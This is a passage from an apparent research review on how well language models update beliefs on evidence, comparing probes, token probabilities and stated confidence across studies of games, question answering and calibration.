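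The same problem affects real models in a milder form. If one model's log ratios are all twice as large as another's, its squared error is four times as large, even though its BCC and gradient are the same. In the published version, Imran and colleagues checked this by changing the temperature. The BCE varied with temperature, while the BCC was more stable. The BCC isn't perfectly invariant because dividing by the temperature changes each token's normalizing constant, and these constants do not fully cancel when the preceding text differs.

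The published gradients and correlations show how little it would take to reverse the ranking. If the expected and observed updates have the same average, then

BCE = V × (1 + k² − 2g)

where V is the variance of the expected updates, g is the gradient and k is the gradient divided by the BCC. The factor in brackets is 0.57 for the smaller Llama model and 0.47 for the larger one, so relative to the size of its expected updates, the larger model makes smaller errors. Its BCE would still be higher if its expected updates had a standard deviation more than 11% above the smaller model's. In the other families the threshold is between 8.5% and 19%. Larger models usually make sharper predictions, so differences of this size are plausible. The bracketed factor is lower for the larger model in all five families, which means that a squared error adjusted for scale would have agreed with the BCC about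 size.

The relationship between size and coherence changed direction between the versions. The read-out stayed the same, and the change of measure does not affect whether a model under-updates. The researchers' explanations changed with the result. In the earlier version, Imran and colleagues suggested that models might suffer from the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", or that training might encourage heuristics over consistent probabilistic reasoning. They also found the result somewhat reassuring, since a model with inconsistent beliefs is less likely to act as an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that pursues its goals as effectively as its information allows. In their poster for the published version, they argue that larger models form more coherent pictures of the world, and they list expected-utility maximization and its risks among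 the implications, provided that models also have coherent preferences.

The published version also reinterprets a 2023 study in which Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and blamed the reversal curse. Imran and colleagues argue that if the curse were responsible, their own larger models should also have done worse. They suspect that Fluri and colleagues' error-based measure penalized the more confident model.

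The BCC has the opposite weakness, since the overall size of the updates doesn't affect it. It rises with model size, which shows that larger models better match the order and relative sizes of the expected updates. Only the gradient measures whether they update by the right amount, and the best gradient in the table is 0.482.

### Instruction-tuned and larger models

Later token-level studies do not show that the pattern extends to models trained to follow instructions. Three address closely related questions, but none fits observed updates to expected ones as Imran and colleagues did.

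Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*, tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 191 graduate-level science questions. They elicited probabilities for the candidate answers, showed the model the result of a check on those answers, and elicited the probabilities again. Their slope, α, comes from the equation

log posterior = α × (log prior + log evidence) + constant

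The median α was almost the same with token-level probabilities (1.000) as with verbalized probabilities (0.998), but the mean was 0.985 with token-level probabilities and only 0.708 with verbalized ones. The researchers attribute the lower mean to formatting problems in about 30% of the stated answers. Both means were below 1, but the shortfall was larger with verbalized probabilities.

An α of 1 matches exact Bayesian updating, but α differs from an update gradient because it multiplies the prior as well as the evidence. If the prior log-odds are 2, the evidence is worth 2 and α is 0.75, the posterior log-odds are 3. The model has moved by 1 instead of 2, a gradient of 0.5. The value of α also depends on how strong the researchers assume the evidence to be. Farmer and colleagues normally assign 90% to the answer that the check supports. When they varied this figure from 51% to 99% for stated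 probabilities from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, α fell from 1.455 to 0.700, so the same answers went from showing too much movement to showing too little. In preliminary tests on base models, they found an α near 0 and a poor fit, possibly because base models do not follow the instructions in the prompt. Imran and colleagues measured a gradient of 0.457 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model using ordinary sentences, which need no instructions.

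Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, used the summed log-probability of an answer string, a read-out much closer to Imran and colleagues'. They gave nine instruction-tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15 (correct answer 127), along with a suggested answer such as 137 from a calculator or a user. They measured how strongly a model's final preference between the suggested and the correct answer depended on its preference before the suggestion. A Bayesian would give the earlier preference a weight of 1, because evidence adds to the prior log-odds without shrinking them. The nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. In every model the weight was lower for a tool's answer than for a user's, and in one small Gemma model it was zero for tools.

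A weight below 1 means the model discards part of its prior, which differs from under-updating and often has the opposite effect. Noise in the measured prior would also lower the weight, so some of the shortfall may come from the measurement. The suggestion added between 7 and 36 to the log-odds of the suggested answer, depending on the model. Whether that is too much depends on how reliable the source is. If a calculator is right 99% of the time and its errors fall evenly on 1,000 wrong answers, its report should add 4.6 + 6.9 = 11.5 to the log-odds of the answer it gives. Only an almost infallible source would justify an increase near 36, but without a stated reliability there is no reference posterior, and so no gradient.

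*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) studies models that other researchers had trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant. The assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns the user's preferences from the flight the user picks. The main tests use the original Gemma 2 9B, a version trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and a version trained on the user's true choices. The version trained on the recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices and roughly chance for the original.

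Here the token probabilities are sharper than those of the reference, the Bayesian assistant. The Bayes-trained model gives its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74 and the model trained on true choices gives 0.72, while the Bayesian assistant gives its own choice 0.46. These are probabilities of recommending a flight, so the gap is not evidence of over-updating. An assistant with modest confidence in its first choice could still recommend it every time. The assistant's 0.46 depends on a setting for how strictly it favours the better flight, and the models' probabilities most closely match the assistant's when Tsvilodub and colleagues make that setting four times as strict. Both trained models also learned from single recommendations or choices, which rewards putting most of the probability on one flight.

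Comparisons between different kinds of model can also involve different elicitation methods. Filbry and colleagues use token-level probabilities for models that answer immediately and verbalized probabilities for models that reason first, so a difference between the two groups could come from the reasoning or from the elicitation method.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained linear probes to decode the models' beliefs about the user's preferences. When they made three of the user's choices random, the decoded beliefs of the Bayes-trained model were much too confident. Raising the decoded probabilities to the power of about 0.2, which divides their log-odds by five, cut the average divergence from the Bayesian assistant's beliefs from 0.58 to 0.059. The researchers suspect the overconfidence came from training the probes only on users who chose consistently.

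## Linear probes and stated estimates in games of hidden information

A model's activations may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Sobotka and colleagues tested for this by applying a linear probe to the model's activations and also asking the model directly, in the same games. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which are all open models trained to follow instructions.

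### The games and the read-outs

In each round of the matrix games, the model and an opponent choose action A or B at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent has a fixed strategy, such as playing A 28% of the time whatever has happened before. For the updating tests, the prompt describes two possible types of opponent with different strategies, and the model has to infer the type from the opponent's past actions. The poker game has three players, 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting, and the hidden variable is an opponent's card. In The Chameleon, a party game, four players each say one word related to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, does not know it and tries to blend in. The others try to identify the chameleon, who tries to guess the secret word.

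Each prompt contains the history of the game and a request for the model's next move. Sobotka and colleagues took the activations at the prompt's last token, because any information that affects the model's choice of move must reach that token. They trained the probe to predict the true value of the hidden variable, such as the opponent's type, from these activations.

For the other read-out, they gave the model the same history followed by a question, such as which card Player 0 is most likely to have. The model wrote out probabilities only for the opponent's strategy and for the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by switching alone. They measured updating only for types, cards and players. The "verbal" beliefs about these are token-level probabilities, so the updating results for the open models compare a probe with these probabilities.

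### One round with numbers

One of the prompts says that the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second type plays A with probability 0.63. If the opponent plays A, the expected update towards the second type is

ln(0.63 / 0.28) = ln(2.25) = 0.81

If the opponent plays B, the log-likelihood ratio for the second type against the first is ln(0.37 / 0.72) = −0.67. A 50% credence in the second type should rise to 69% after A or fall to 34% after B.

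Suppose that after the opponent plays A, the probe's output rises from 50% to 69% and the token-level probability rises from 50% to 55%. The observed updates are 0.81 and 0.20. If the same proportions held in every game, the gradients would be 1 and 0.25. Sobotka and colleagues fit a line across all games at the same round (800 for the matrix games), so each round has its own gradient and BCC.

The strategies in the matrix games are known, so the expected updates contain no measurement error. Attenuation therefore cannot lower the gradient in these games, though it may have done so for Imran and colleagues. It is possible in The Chameleon, as in poker, because the researchers had to estimate the likelihoods. To do so in The Chameleon, they told the speaking model in turn that each player was the chameleon and read its probability for the word it had actually said.

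### What each read-out showed

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of the five inference tasks: the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. For the equilibrium, the models' written probabilities were less accurate than a baseline that always gave the average from the training data.

In the fifth task, guessing the secret word, the models' answers were more accurate than the internal read-out, the reverse of the other four tasks. Sobotka and colleagues considered an ordinary linear probe unsuitable for the words, so they instead measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's own vectors for the 16 candidates. This method involves no training on correct answers, and they attribute the reversal to that difference. If they are right, some of the probes' advantage in the other tasks may come from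 having been trained on correct answers.

In the early rounds, updates measured with the probe had a much higher BCC than those measured from token probabilities. Both BCCs then declined, and the probe's fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. For Llama in the matrix games, the probe's gradient was about 1 in the early rounds and later fell below 1. By this measure, Llama updated by the right amount at first and then under-updated.

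It is less clear whether token probabilities would lead to a different conclusion about the early rounds. Sobotka and colleagues plot the gradients for token probabilities but discuss only their decline, and their main comparison between the two read-outs uses the BCC. A lower BCC does not imply a lower gradient, because the gradient also depends on how widely the observed updates vary. The results they state therefore show that the read-outs differ in coherence, but not that the conclusion changes from correct updating to under-updating.

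The researchers also tested base versions of the two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The probes were again more accurate in most cases, but these tests did not cover updating, so the results cannot be compared with Imran and colleagues' gradients for base models.

The researchers had no access to the activations of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released between August 2025 and March 2026, so they could use only the models' answers. The BCC and the gradient fell over the rounds for these models too, though more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering. The decline persisted when the prompts presented the matrix games as business decisions by a chief executive.

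A different experiment suggests that asking for a written number does not solve the problem. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) compared normalized action-token probabilities with decimal numbers that the models wrote, using four versions of a Qwen model and six game histories of ten rounds each. Both kinds of estimate had larger errors than a constant guess in all four versions. The experiment provides little information about the size of the errors because it used only six histories.

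### Why the measured updates shrink

Models may lose track of earlier evidence. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes on Llama's activations in round 15 of the matrix games to decode each of the opponent's past actions. The probes decoded the first and latest actions most accurately and those in the middle least accurately.

If a model's estimate uses only the first action and the latest one, each round adds new evidence but drops the evidence from the round before. With the two strategies above and equally common types, the gradient would be about 0.88 and the BCC about 0.66. Forgetting of this kind lowers the BCC much more than the gradient, so it would not explain a steep fall in the gradient.

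The probe itself could also cause a decline. Suppose the activations encode the share of A's so far, and the probe uses the same weights in every round. Going from one A in two rounds to two in three raises the share by 17 percentage points, while going from five in ten to six in eleven raises it by less than 5. The new action is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the probe would show an update about a quarter as large in the second. A later layer could still multiply the share by the number of rounds and arrive at the correct credence.

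This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gradients also fell for the API-only models, which the researchers did not probe. But it could make the decline look steeper in one read-out than in the other. Checking the probe's calibration separately for each round would help detect the problem.

### Does the probe read an inference or make one?

The researchers trained the probes on thousands of games with known outcomes, which gave the probes an advantage over the models' answers. This training can correct a constant bias towards one answer or an overall compression of the log-odds. Such corrections could explain a better gradient but not a higher BCC, because they do not change the BCC.

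More troublingly, the probe might do well because training taught it to combine pieces of information that the model never puts together. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained another linear predictor on the raw observations: past actions and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the possible strategies. This predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, since the strategy is close to the share of A's in the history. It did no better than chance on the opponent's type and the Nash equilibrium, while the probe did well on both.

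This result shows that the network performs part of the computation. The correct log-odds for the type are the number of A's times one logarithm plus the number of B's times another, and the logarithms depend on strategies that change from game to game. A linear predictor cannot multiply the counts by the logarithms, so the network must have transformed the observations into a form more useful to a linear probe. But the probe could still be doing the final addition. A baseline that can multiply its inputs would be a harder test.

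The researchers also measured how easily a probe can learn the type from the activations. Their method counts the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, including the extra bits due to the probe's mistakes while it is still learning. At the best layer, the activations reduced the number of bits by a factor of 1.85 for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen3 and 1.20 for gpt-oss, where a factor of 1 would mean no reduction. The information is therefore fairly easy to extract from the two larger models, which makes it less likely that the probe is doing all the inference.

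None of this shows that the model relies on the information. Another of their tests suggests that the choice of labels is especially important. They trained some probes to predict the true hidden variable and others to predict the model's own answer about it, and the model's answer was easier to decode. The same activations therefore contain both an accurate estimate and the less accurate one that the model reports, and the training labels determine which one a probe picks out.

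To test whether the model uses the estimate, Sobotka and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model chose its move, a technique called steering. They then compared its choices with those it made when the opponent actually had the strategy they had steered toward. In the matrix games, steering brought the two sets of choices closer together in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to 50%. A weak effect could mean that the model makes little use of the estimate, or that the probe captured only part of a larger representation. The steering in the matrix games targeted the opponent's strategy, whereas the updating results are about the opponent's type.

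Results from a harder version of the matrix games also suggest that the models can choose well without relying on the decoded type. The prompt described each type only by its payoffs, so to identify the type, the model had to calculate each type's equilibrium strategy and compare it with the opponent's actions. The type was hardest or nearly hardest to decode in this version, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted on the payoffs and the history without first estimating the type.

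Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar separation in their flight-recommendation task. They could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, and in the model trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, the decoded updates correlated with the correct ones at 0.59. But the accuracy of the decoded beliefs in a given conversation did not predict how closely the model's recommendation probabilities matched the assistant's, whereas the accuracy of decoded recommendation probabilities did.

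Their interventions show that the beliefs still have some influence. When they inserted a particular prior into the Bayes-trained model's activations, its recommendations changed, though no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. Transferring the Bayes-trained model's beliefs into the model trained on users' true choices made the latter agree with the Bayesian assistant more often, but still less often than the Bayes-trained model did.

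Sobotka and colleagues' definition of internal belief does not require the model to use the belief. Under that definition, Llama's internal beliefs update correctly in the early rounds. Someone who thinks a belief must guide behaviour could accept the same gradient and conclude only that the activations contain enough information for a trained probe's estimates to update correctly.

### Whether a probe keeps its meaning as text is added

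A probe can measure an update only if it measures the same thing before and after the evidence, but added text can change activations for reasons unrelated to the truth of the hypothesis. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with probes for whether a statement is true. They compared the probe's output for a hypothesis alone with its output when a premise came first. They also replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters, neither of which should affect the output.

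Probes trained on statements without premises moved in the right direction when the premise was relevant, but unrelated premises and random characters often moved them by about as much. For one such probe on Llama 2 7B, with school science questions, the average effect of random characters was 1.04 times that of the real premise. Training the same kind of probe on examples with premises cut this ratio to 0.52. Token probabilities had the same weakness, with a ratio of 0.96.

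Random shifts of this kind would only lower the BCC, but a consistent shift towards "true" would act like the offset from a longer prompt. Running the same probe with irrelevant text of similar length would help to tell the two apart.

The results also show how much the measured size of an effect can depend on the read-out. The table gives the average credence in hypotheses that the premise supports, both when the prompt describes the premise as incorrect and when it describes the premise as correct. The last column is calculated from these averages.

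| Read-out (Llama 2 7B, science questions) | Premise called incorrect | Premise called correct | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level probability | 52% | 61% | 0.37 |
| Probe trained without premises | 59% | 78% | 0.90 |
| Probe trained with premises | 60% | 92% | 2.04 |

The largest difference is more than five times the smallest, even though the model and the evidence are the same. All three read-outs move in the right direction, but the data include no reference posterior for judging which one moves by the right amount.

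Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the truth direction has a causal role. When they moved Llama 2 13B's activations for a premise towards "false" along this direction, the probe's credence in hypotheses that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points. This is evidence that the network uses the direction when it relates one sentence to another. But they measured the outcome with the same direction, so the experiment does not show an effect on the model's answers.

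Added text can also change the scale of a probe's output. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the activations that lead to true and false completions of the same statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Across four models and eight datasets, the passage multiplied the average distance between the two sets of activations in the final layer by 0.85 to 1.34. It also changed the direction from one set to the other.

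A change of scale between the prior and the posterior can make a correct update look too large or too small. Suppose a model's log-odds rise correctly from 2 to 2.81 after the opponent plays A. If the added text also multiplies the probe's output by 1.34, the measured posterior is 3.77 and the gradient is 2.2, which looks like over-updating. With a multiplier of 0.85, the posterior is 2.39 and the gradient 0.48, which looks like under-updating. These figures assume that a fixed probe's output changes in proportion to the distance, which Adarsh and colleagues did not test. A change of direction would usually reduce the output further.

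A conversation can reverse a probe's output. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer, the probes' output reversed, even for basic science questions. This suggests that the probes had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

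They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to identify factual answers in both situations. The new probe still reversed when they replayed a conversation in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god, rating false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. Its output for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in the same direction, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

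The conversation contained no good evidence about chakras, so someone who took either read-out as a credence would conclude that the model had over-updated. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's output swung back and forth as the speaker changed, while science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect on it. Researchers studying updating could therefore mistake a change of role for a response to evidence, and agreement between the probe and the answers would not rule this out.

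Not every change of format affects a probe this way. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a truth probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. The probe's direction still separated true from false statements, and only the offset changed. The change in offset would cancel out of an update if both measurements used the chat format, but not if the prior came from plain text and the posterior from a chat.

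Reading a different token and changing the training data can also make a probe more robust. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a standard truth probe performed close to chance when a model played a persona that contradicted the facts. Performance improved when the researchers read the activations at the end of the reply instead of the end of the statement, added chat formatting, and trained the probe on questions that required the model to give the opposite answer.

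Sobotka and colleagues trained their probes on histories from the same games and in the same format, so the probes are less prone to these problems than a general truth probe. Each new round adds one line to the kind of prompt used in training, and the model's role stays the same. However, the scale of the probes' output may still change as the history grows.

Even a stable probe may not track the confidence that a model states. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an earlier study by Miao and Ungar, which found that the direction a probe uses to predict whether an answer is correct is almost at right angles to the direction behind verbalized confidence. Activations can move along one direction without moving along the other, so the gradient of the stated probabilities can't be inferred from a gradient measured with the probe. In its own experiments, *Not One Belief* fitted a probe after a model's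 first answer, left it unchanged and followed its output after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept.

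## Three read-outs of the same evidence in question answering

Kim and colleagues compared verbalized probability, token-level probability and sampling frequency in OpenAI's 2024 releases of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Their results may not hold for later models.

### The questions and the evidence

The questions come from SciQ (school science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Each comes with an explanation or passage that helps to reach the right answer, which is the correct evidence. Kim and colleagues also made five altered versions:

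- Coincidental evidence names the right answer for a bad reason. In one example, someone at a trivia night guesses "hemoglobin" because it sounds scientific. In GSM8K, faulty working ends in the right number.
- Irrelevant evidence is the explanation for a different question in the same dataset.
- Conflicting evidence replaces every sentence with a false one on the same subject.
- Incomplete evidence keeps about half of the sentences.
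- Contradictory evidence keeps them all and adds false versions of half of them.

To get a verbalized probability, they asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. For the other two read-outs, they asked only for the guess. Their token-level probability is the probability the model assigns to its own guess, and their sampling frequency is the share of replies that agree with the most common reply. Because the prompts differ and each reply is a random draw, the three numbers can belong to three different guesses.

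The table shows the percentage-point change in average confidence from its level without evidence. Each figure is an average over the six combinations of model and dataset. The number in brackets is Kim and colleagues' p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the evidence had no effect.

| Evidence | Verbalized probability | Token-level probability | Sampling frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
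| Correct | +9.9 (0.033) | +27.0 (0.062) | +21.8 (0.069) |
| Coincidental | +1.4 (0.78) | +22.7 (0.074) | +17.2 (0.083) |
| Irrelevant | −6.4 (0.059) | −6.4 (0.012) | −2.8 (0.37) |
| Conflicting | 0.0 (0.99) | +7.5 (0.45) | +6.8 (0.39) |
| Incomplete | +7.0 (0.084) | +19.7 (0.082) | +16.6 (0.085) |
| Contradictory | +8.3 (0.035) | +24.1 (0.056) | +19.3 (0.060) |

### Where the read-outs disagree

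Correct evidence raised confidence in all six combinations on every read-out. Contradictory evidence raised it almost as much on average, although a third of its sentences were false.

With coincidental evidence, stated confidence fell in five of the six combinations, while token probability and sampling frequency rose in all six. The average change in stated confidence was still positive, but only because of a 25-point rise for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, stated confidence fell from 92% to 83%, while token probability rose from 35% to 54% and sampling frequency from 51% to 68%.

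A researcher with only the stated probabilities might conclude that models sensibly ignore a lucky guess. Either of the other read-outs would suggest that a lucky guess persuades models nearly as well as a proper explanation. It is hard to say which reaction would be correct, because a guess is some evidence for an answer if the guesser does better than chance, and nobody specified how often these guessers are right.

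With irrelevant evidence, stated confidence and token probability both fell by 6.4 points on average, but only the drop in token probability is statistically significant. Token probability fell in all six combinations. Stated confidence fell in five and rose slightly in one, and its changes varied more, which weakens the significance test. Someone who had only token probabilities would conclude that unrelated text distracts the models, while someone with only sampling frequencies would find no clear effect and might wrongly take this as proof that the models ignore such text.

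The sampling result also depends on a doubtful number. GPT-4o's sampling frequency on TriviaQA rose from 84.5% without evidence to 94.3% with it, the only rise among the six combinations. For the case without evidence, Kim and colleagues also report an accuracy of 94.5% and an expected calibration error of 5.3 points. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so it cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, which is 10 points here. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong. If the 84.5% should be 94.5%, sampling frequency fell in all six, the p-value is about 0.03, and sampling agrees with token probability.

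In a second task, which used only SciQ, Kim and colleagues compared stronger and weaker evidence for the same right answer, such as a controlled experiment and an eyewitness account. Stronger evidence led to higher stated confidence (p = 0.015) and sampling frequency (p = 0.038), but token probability did not differ significantly (p = 0.76). Sampling frequency therefore agreed with stated confidence in this task, although it had agreed with token probability when the evidence was coincidental.

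### How much six averages can show

Each p-value in the table comes from a paired t-test on six averages, so thousands of answers count as only six data points. These six are not independent, because they share two models and three sets of questions. Even if no evidence had any effect, about one of the table's 18 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance. The p-values of about 0.08 for coincidental evidence are therefore weak support for a rise, and the 0.78 for stated confidence does not rule out a change.

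To test whether two read-outs differ, it is better to compare their changes within each combination, since a significant change on one and a non-significant change on the other do not show a difference. For coincidental evidence, the p-value is about 0.02 when stated confidence is compared with either token probability or sampling frequency, so the disagreement is better supported than the separate p-values suggest. For irrelevant evidence, the p-value for token probability compared with sampling frequency is about 0.08.

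Kim and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, another 2024 model, on 200 questions per dataset. Coincidental evidence again lowered stated confidence and raised token probability on all three datasets, as did conflicting evidence. On GSM8K, conflicting evidence lowered stated confidence from 99% to 55% and raised token probability from 83% to 91%. The one exception to the rule for correct evidence was Gemini's stated confidence on TriviaQA, which fell from 91% to 88% even though its accuracy rose.

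The wording of the prompt may explain part of this, because the model is told to give the probability that its guess is correct "based on the given evidence". A model that took this literally would state a low number whenever the passage did not support its guess, even if it was sure of the answer from its training. With irrelevant passages, Gemini's stated confidence fell by 38 to 46 points and its token probability fell by less than 4.

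### The answer can change between the two readings

All these numbers measure a model's confidence in its own answer, and the model gives a new answer each time. If the evidence changes the answer, the numbers before and after it measure confidence in different propositions.

Without evidence, GPT-3.5 answered 7.8% of GSM8K questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 74%. When it was given conflicting evidence, here a worked solution full of false statements, its accuracy fell to 2.3% and its stated confidence rose to 93%. Token probability also rose from 22% to 74%, and sampling frequency from 42% to 84%. Because all three read-outs rose, comparing them would not reveal that the model had become less accurate.

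Suppose the model first answers 40 with 74% confidence, then reads the false solution and answers 52 with 93% confidence. Its credence in 40 has fallen from 74% to at most 7%, and its credence in 52 has risen from at most 26% to 93%. Each change is at least 3.6 in log-odds. Subtracting the first confidence from the second, also in log-odds, gives a rise of 1.5, which is not the update for either answer.

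With correct evidence, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 7.8% to 95.1%, so at least 87% of its answers changed. Its stated confidence rose from 74% to almost 100%. Kim and colleagues count this rise as a case of evidence confirming a hypothesis, although for most of these questions the evidence had refuted the model's initial answer.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the share of false sentences. When the share rose from 30% to 100%, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77% to 2%, but its stated confidence fell only from 96% to 93%. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suggests a mechanism for such results. In the models it examines, the components that inflate stated confidence respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

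Given conflicting evidence, GPT-3.5 became more confident in whatever it answered, but its credence in a fixed hypothesis, the correct answer, fell when measured by sampling. Kim and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens, so the share of correct replies estimates the average sampling frequency of the correct answer. That share fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

This one combination is also why the p-value for conflicting evidence is 0.99. In the other five, stated confidence fell by 2 to 5 points, and a test on those five alone gives a p-value of about 0.002. Dropping a case after seeing the results is not a fair test, but it shows that the average change of zero combines five small falls and one large rise.

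### Why a verdict needs a fixed hypothesis

A reference posterior is the posterior of a particular proposition. Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, and a model with a credence of 60% in X receives evidence for Y with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. The odds on Y should rise from 2:3 to 3:2, so an exact Bayesian would switch its answer to Y, with a credence of 60% in Y. Its confidence in its own answer would be 60% before and after the evidence, although its credence in X would have fallen to 40%.

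A model that moves half as far in log-odds as it should ends at 50% for each answer. Its confidence in its own answer falls from 60% to 50% when it should have stayed the same, so the model seems to have reacted too strongly. But measured by its credence in X, it has under-updated, with a gradient of 0.5.

Measuring only a model's confidence in its own answer can hide the direction of the evidence. Suppose an exact Bayesian starts with 60% in X and 40% in Y. Evidence for Y with a likelihood ratio of 6 would take it to 80% in Y, and evidence for X with a likelihood ratio of 2.67 would take it to 80% in X. Its confidence in its own answer rises by 20 points in both cases, even though its answer changes from X to Y in the first.

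To avoid this, the researcher can choose a proposition, "the answer is X", before the first reading and keep it for the second. The researcher can ask the model to state the proposition's probability, read the token probability of X, or count the samples that give X. Kim and colleagues' tables cannot show whether a model over- or under-updates, because they contain neither a fixed hypothesis nor a reference posterior.

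Researchers who have only a model's confidence in its own answers can at least separate the cases in which the answer changed. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, did this for RAG, where a model answers using retrieved documents. One of their measures, semantic entropy, groups sampled replies by meaning and is higher when the model is less certain. They gave Llama 2 7B an irrelevant document with each question from PopQA, a factual question set. Average semantic entropy fell from 4.86 to 4.37, as if the document had made the model more certain, but the average rose from 3.90 to 4.32 in cases where the answer stayed the same.

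All seven uncertainty measures fell overall, but six rose in the cases where the answer stayed the same, three of them significantly. These results differ only in which cases they include, since the read-out was the same. Sorting cases by whether the answer changed is still no substitute for a fixed hypothesis, because it selects questions on which the model was more certain from the start.

### Comparisons on newer models

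Later studies compare several read-outs on newer open models, but with other kinds of evidence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested the 2024 models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They revealed clues to a hidden answer one at a time and, after each clue, measured the model's confidence in its current guess and in the correct answer. In one game, the clues describe an inland, tropical city in Asia, and the answer is Bogor in Indonesia. A model that has guessed Jakarta, which is on the coast, should become less confident in that guess and more confident in Bogor when it learns that the city is inland. Across their experiments, confidence in the correct answer rose more steadily than confidence in the current guess.

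Zhang and colleagues score this steadiness from −1 to 1, where 1 means that confidence rises with every clue and 0 means no overall trend. The score doesn't measure whether confidence rises by the right amount. For Llama 3.1 8B in the city game, it was −0.07 for stated confidence, 0.09 for sampling frequency and 0.20 for the token-level probability that the answer is true. When the model reasoned in writing before stating its confidence, the score was 0.38, which suggests that the clues tended to raise confidence, whereas −0.07 suggests that they had no consistent effect.

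*Not One Belief* compares read-outs on the same replies, which removes the problem of mismatched guesses. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, asking the model to answer again without any new evidence lowered stated confidence by 10 points and raised the average token probability of the answer by 14. The token-level probability that the answer is true rose by less than 1 point. When the user supplied the correct answer, this last read-out rose by 15 points where the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but falls elsewhere cancelled this out, leaving an average change of −0.3 points. The read-outs also disagreed in other models, though not always in the same directions. In Phi-4, for example, stated confidence rose after all four main kinds of user message.

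Even for a fixed answer, token probability depends heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models, including the more recent Qwen3.5-9B, on four datasets. They changed only the text before each answer, keeping the answer and its stated confidence the same. The average token probability of the answers was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. Although the models had received no evidence, the difference between these averages is about 2.7 in log-odds, more than the 2.20 that the single red ball justifies.

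In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. These reversals concern the calibration of the read-outs rather than conclusions about updating. Kim and Kang traced most of the shift to the instruction in the prompt, so a study of updating should use the same instruction before and after the evidence.

A study of belief updating should present the answer in the same way when measuring the prior and the posterior. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own reply rather than the user's. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models stated more confidence in the same unfinished reasoning when the prompt contained additional context. If a researcher takes the prior from a model's own reply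 and the posterior from a prompt in which the user proposes the same answer, the measured update will include a fall in confidence that the evidence did not cause.

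## Tasks with a known correct posterior: coins, guessing games and repeated samples

Coin tossing is the simplest task for which researchers can calculate the correct posterior exactly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models broadly follow this posterior as they see more tosses, and that their errors come mainly from biased priors rather than faulty updates. Later coin studies found larger errors, whose size and direction depend on the question the model has to answer.

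### Predicting the next toss

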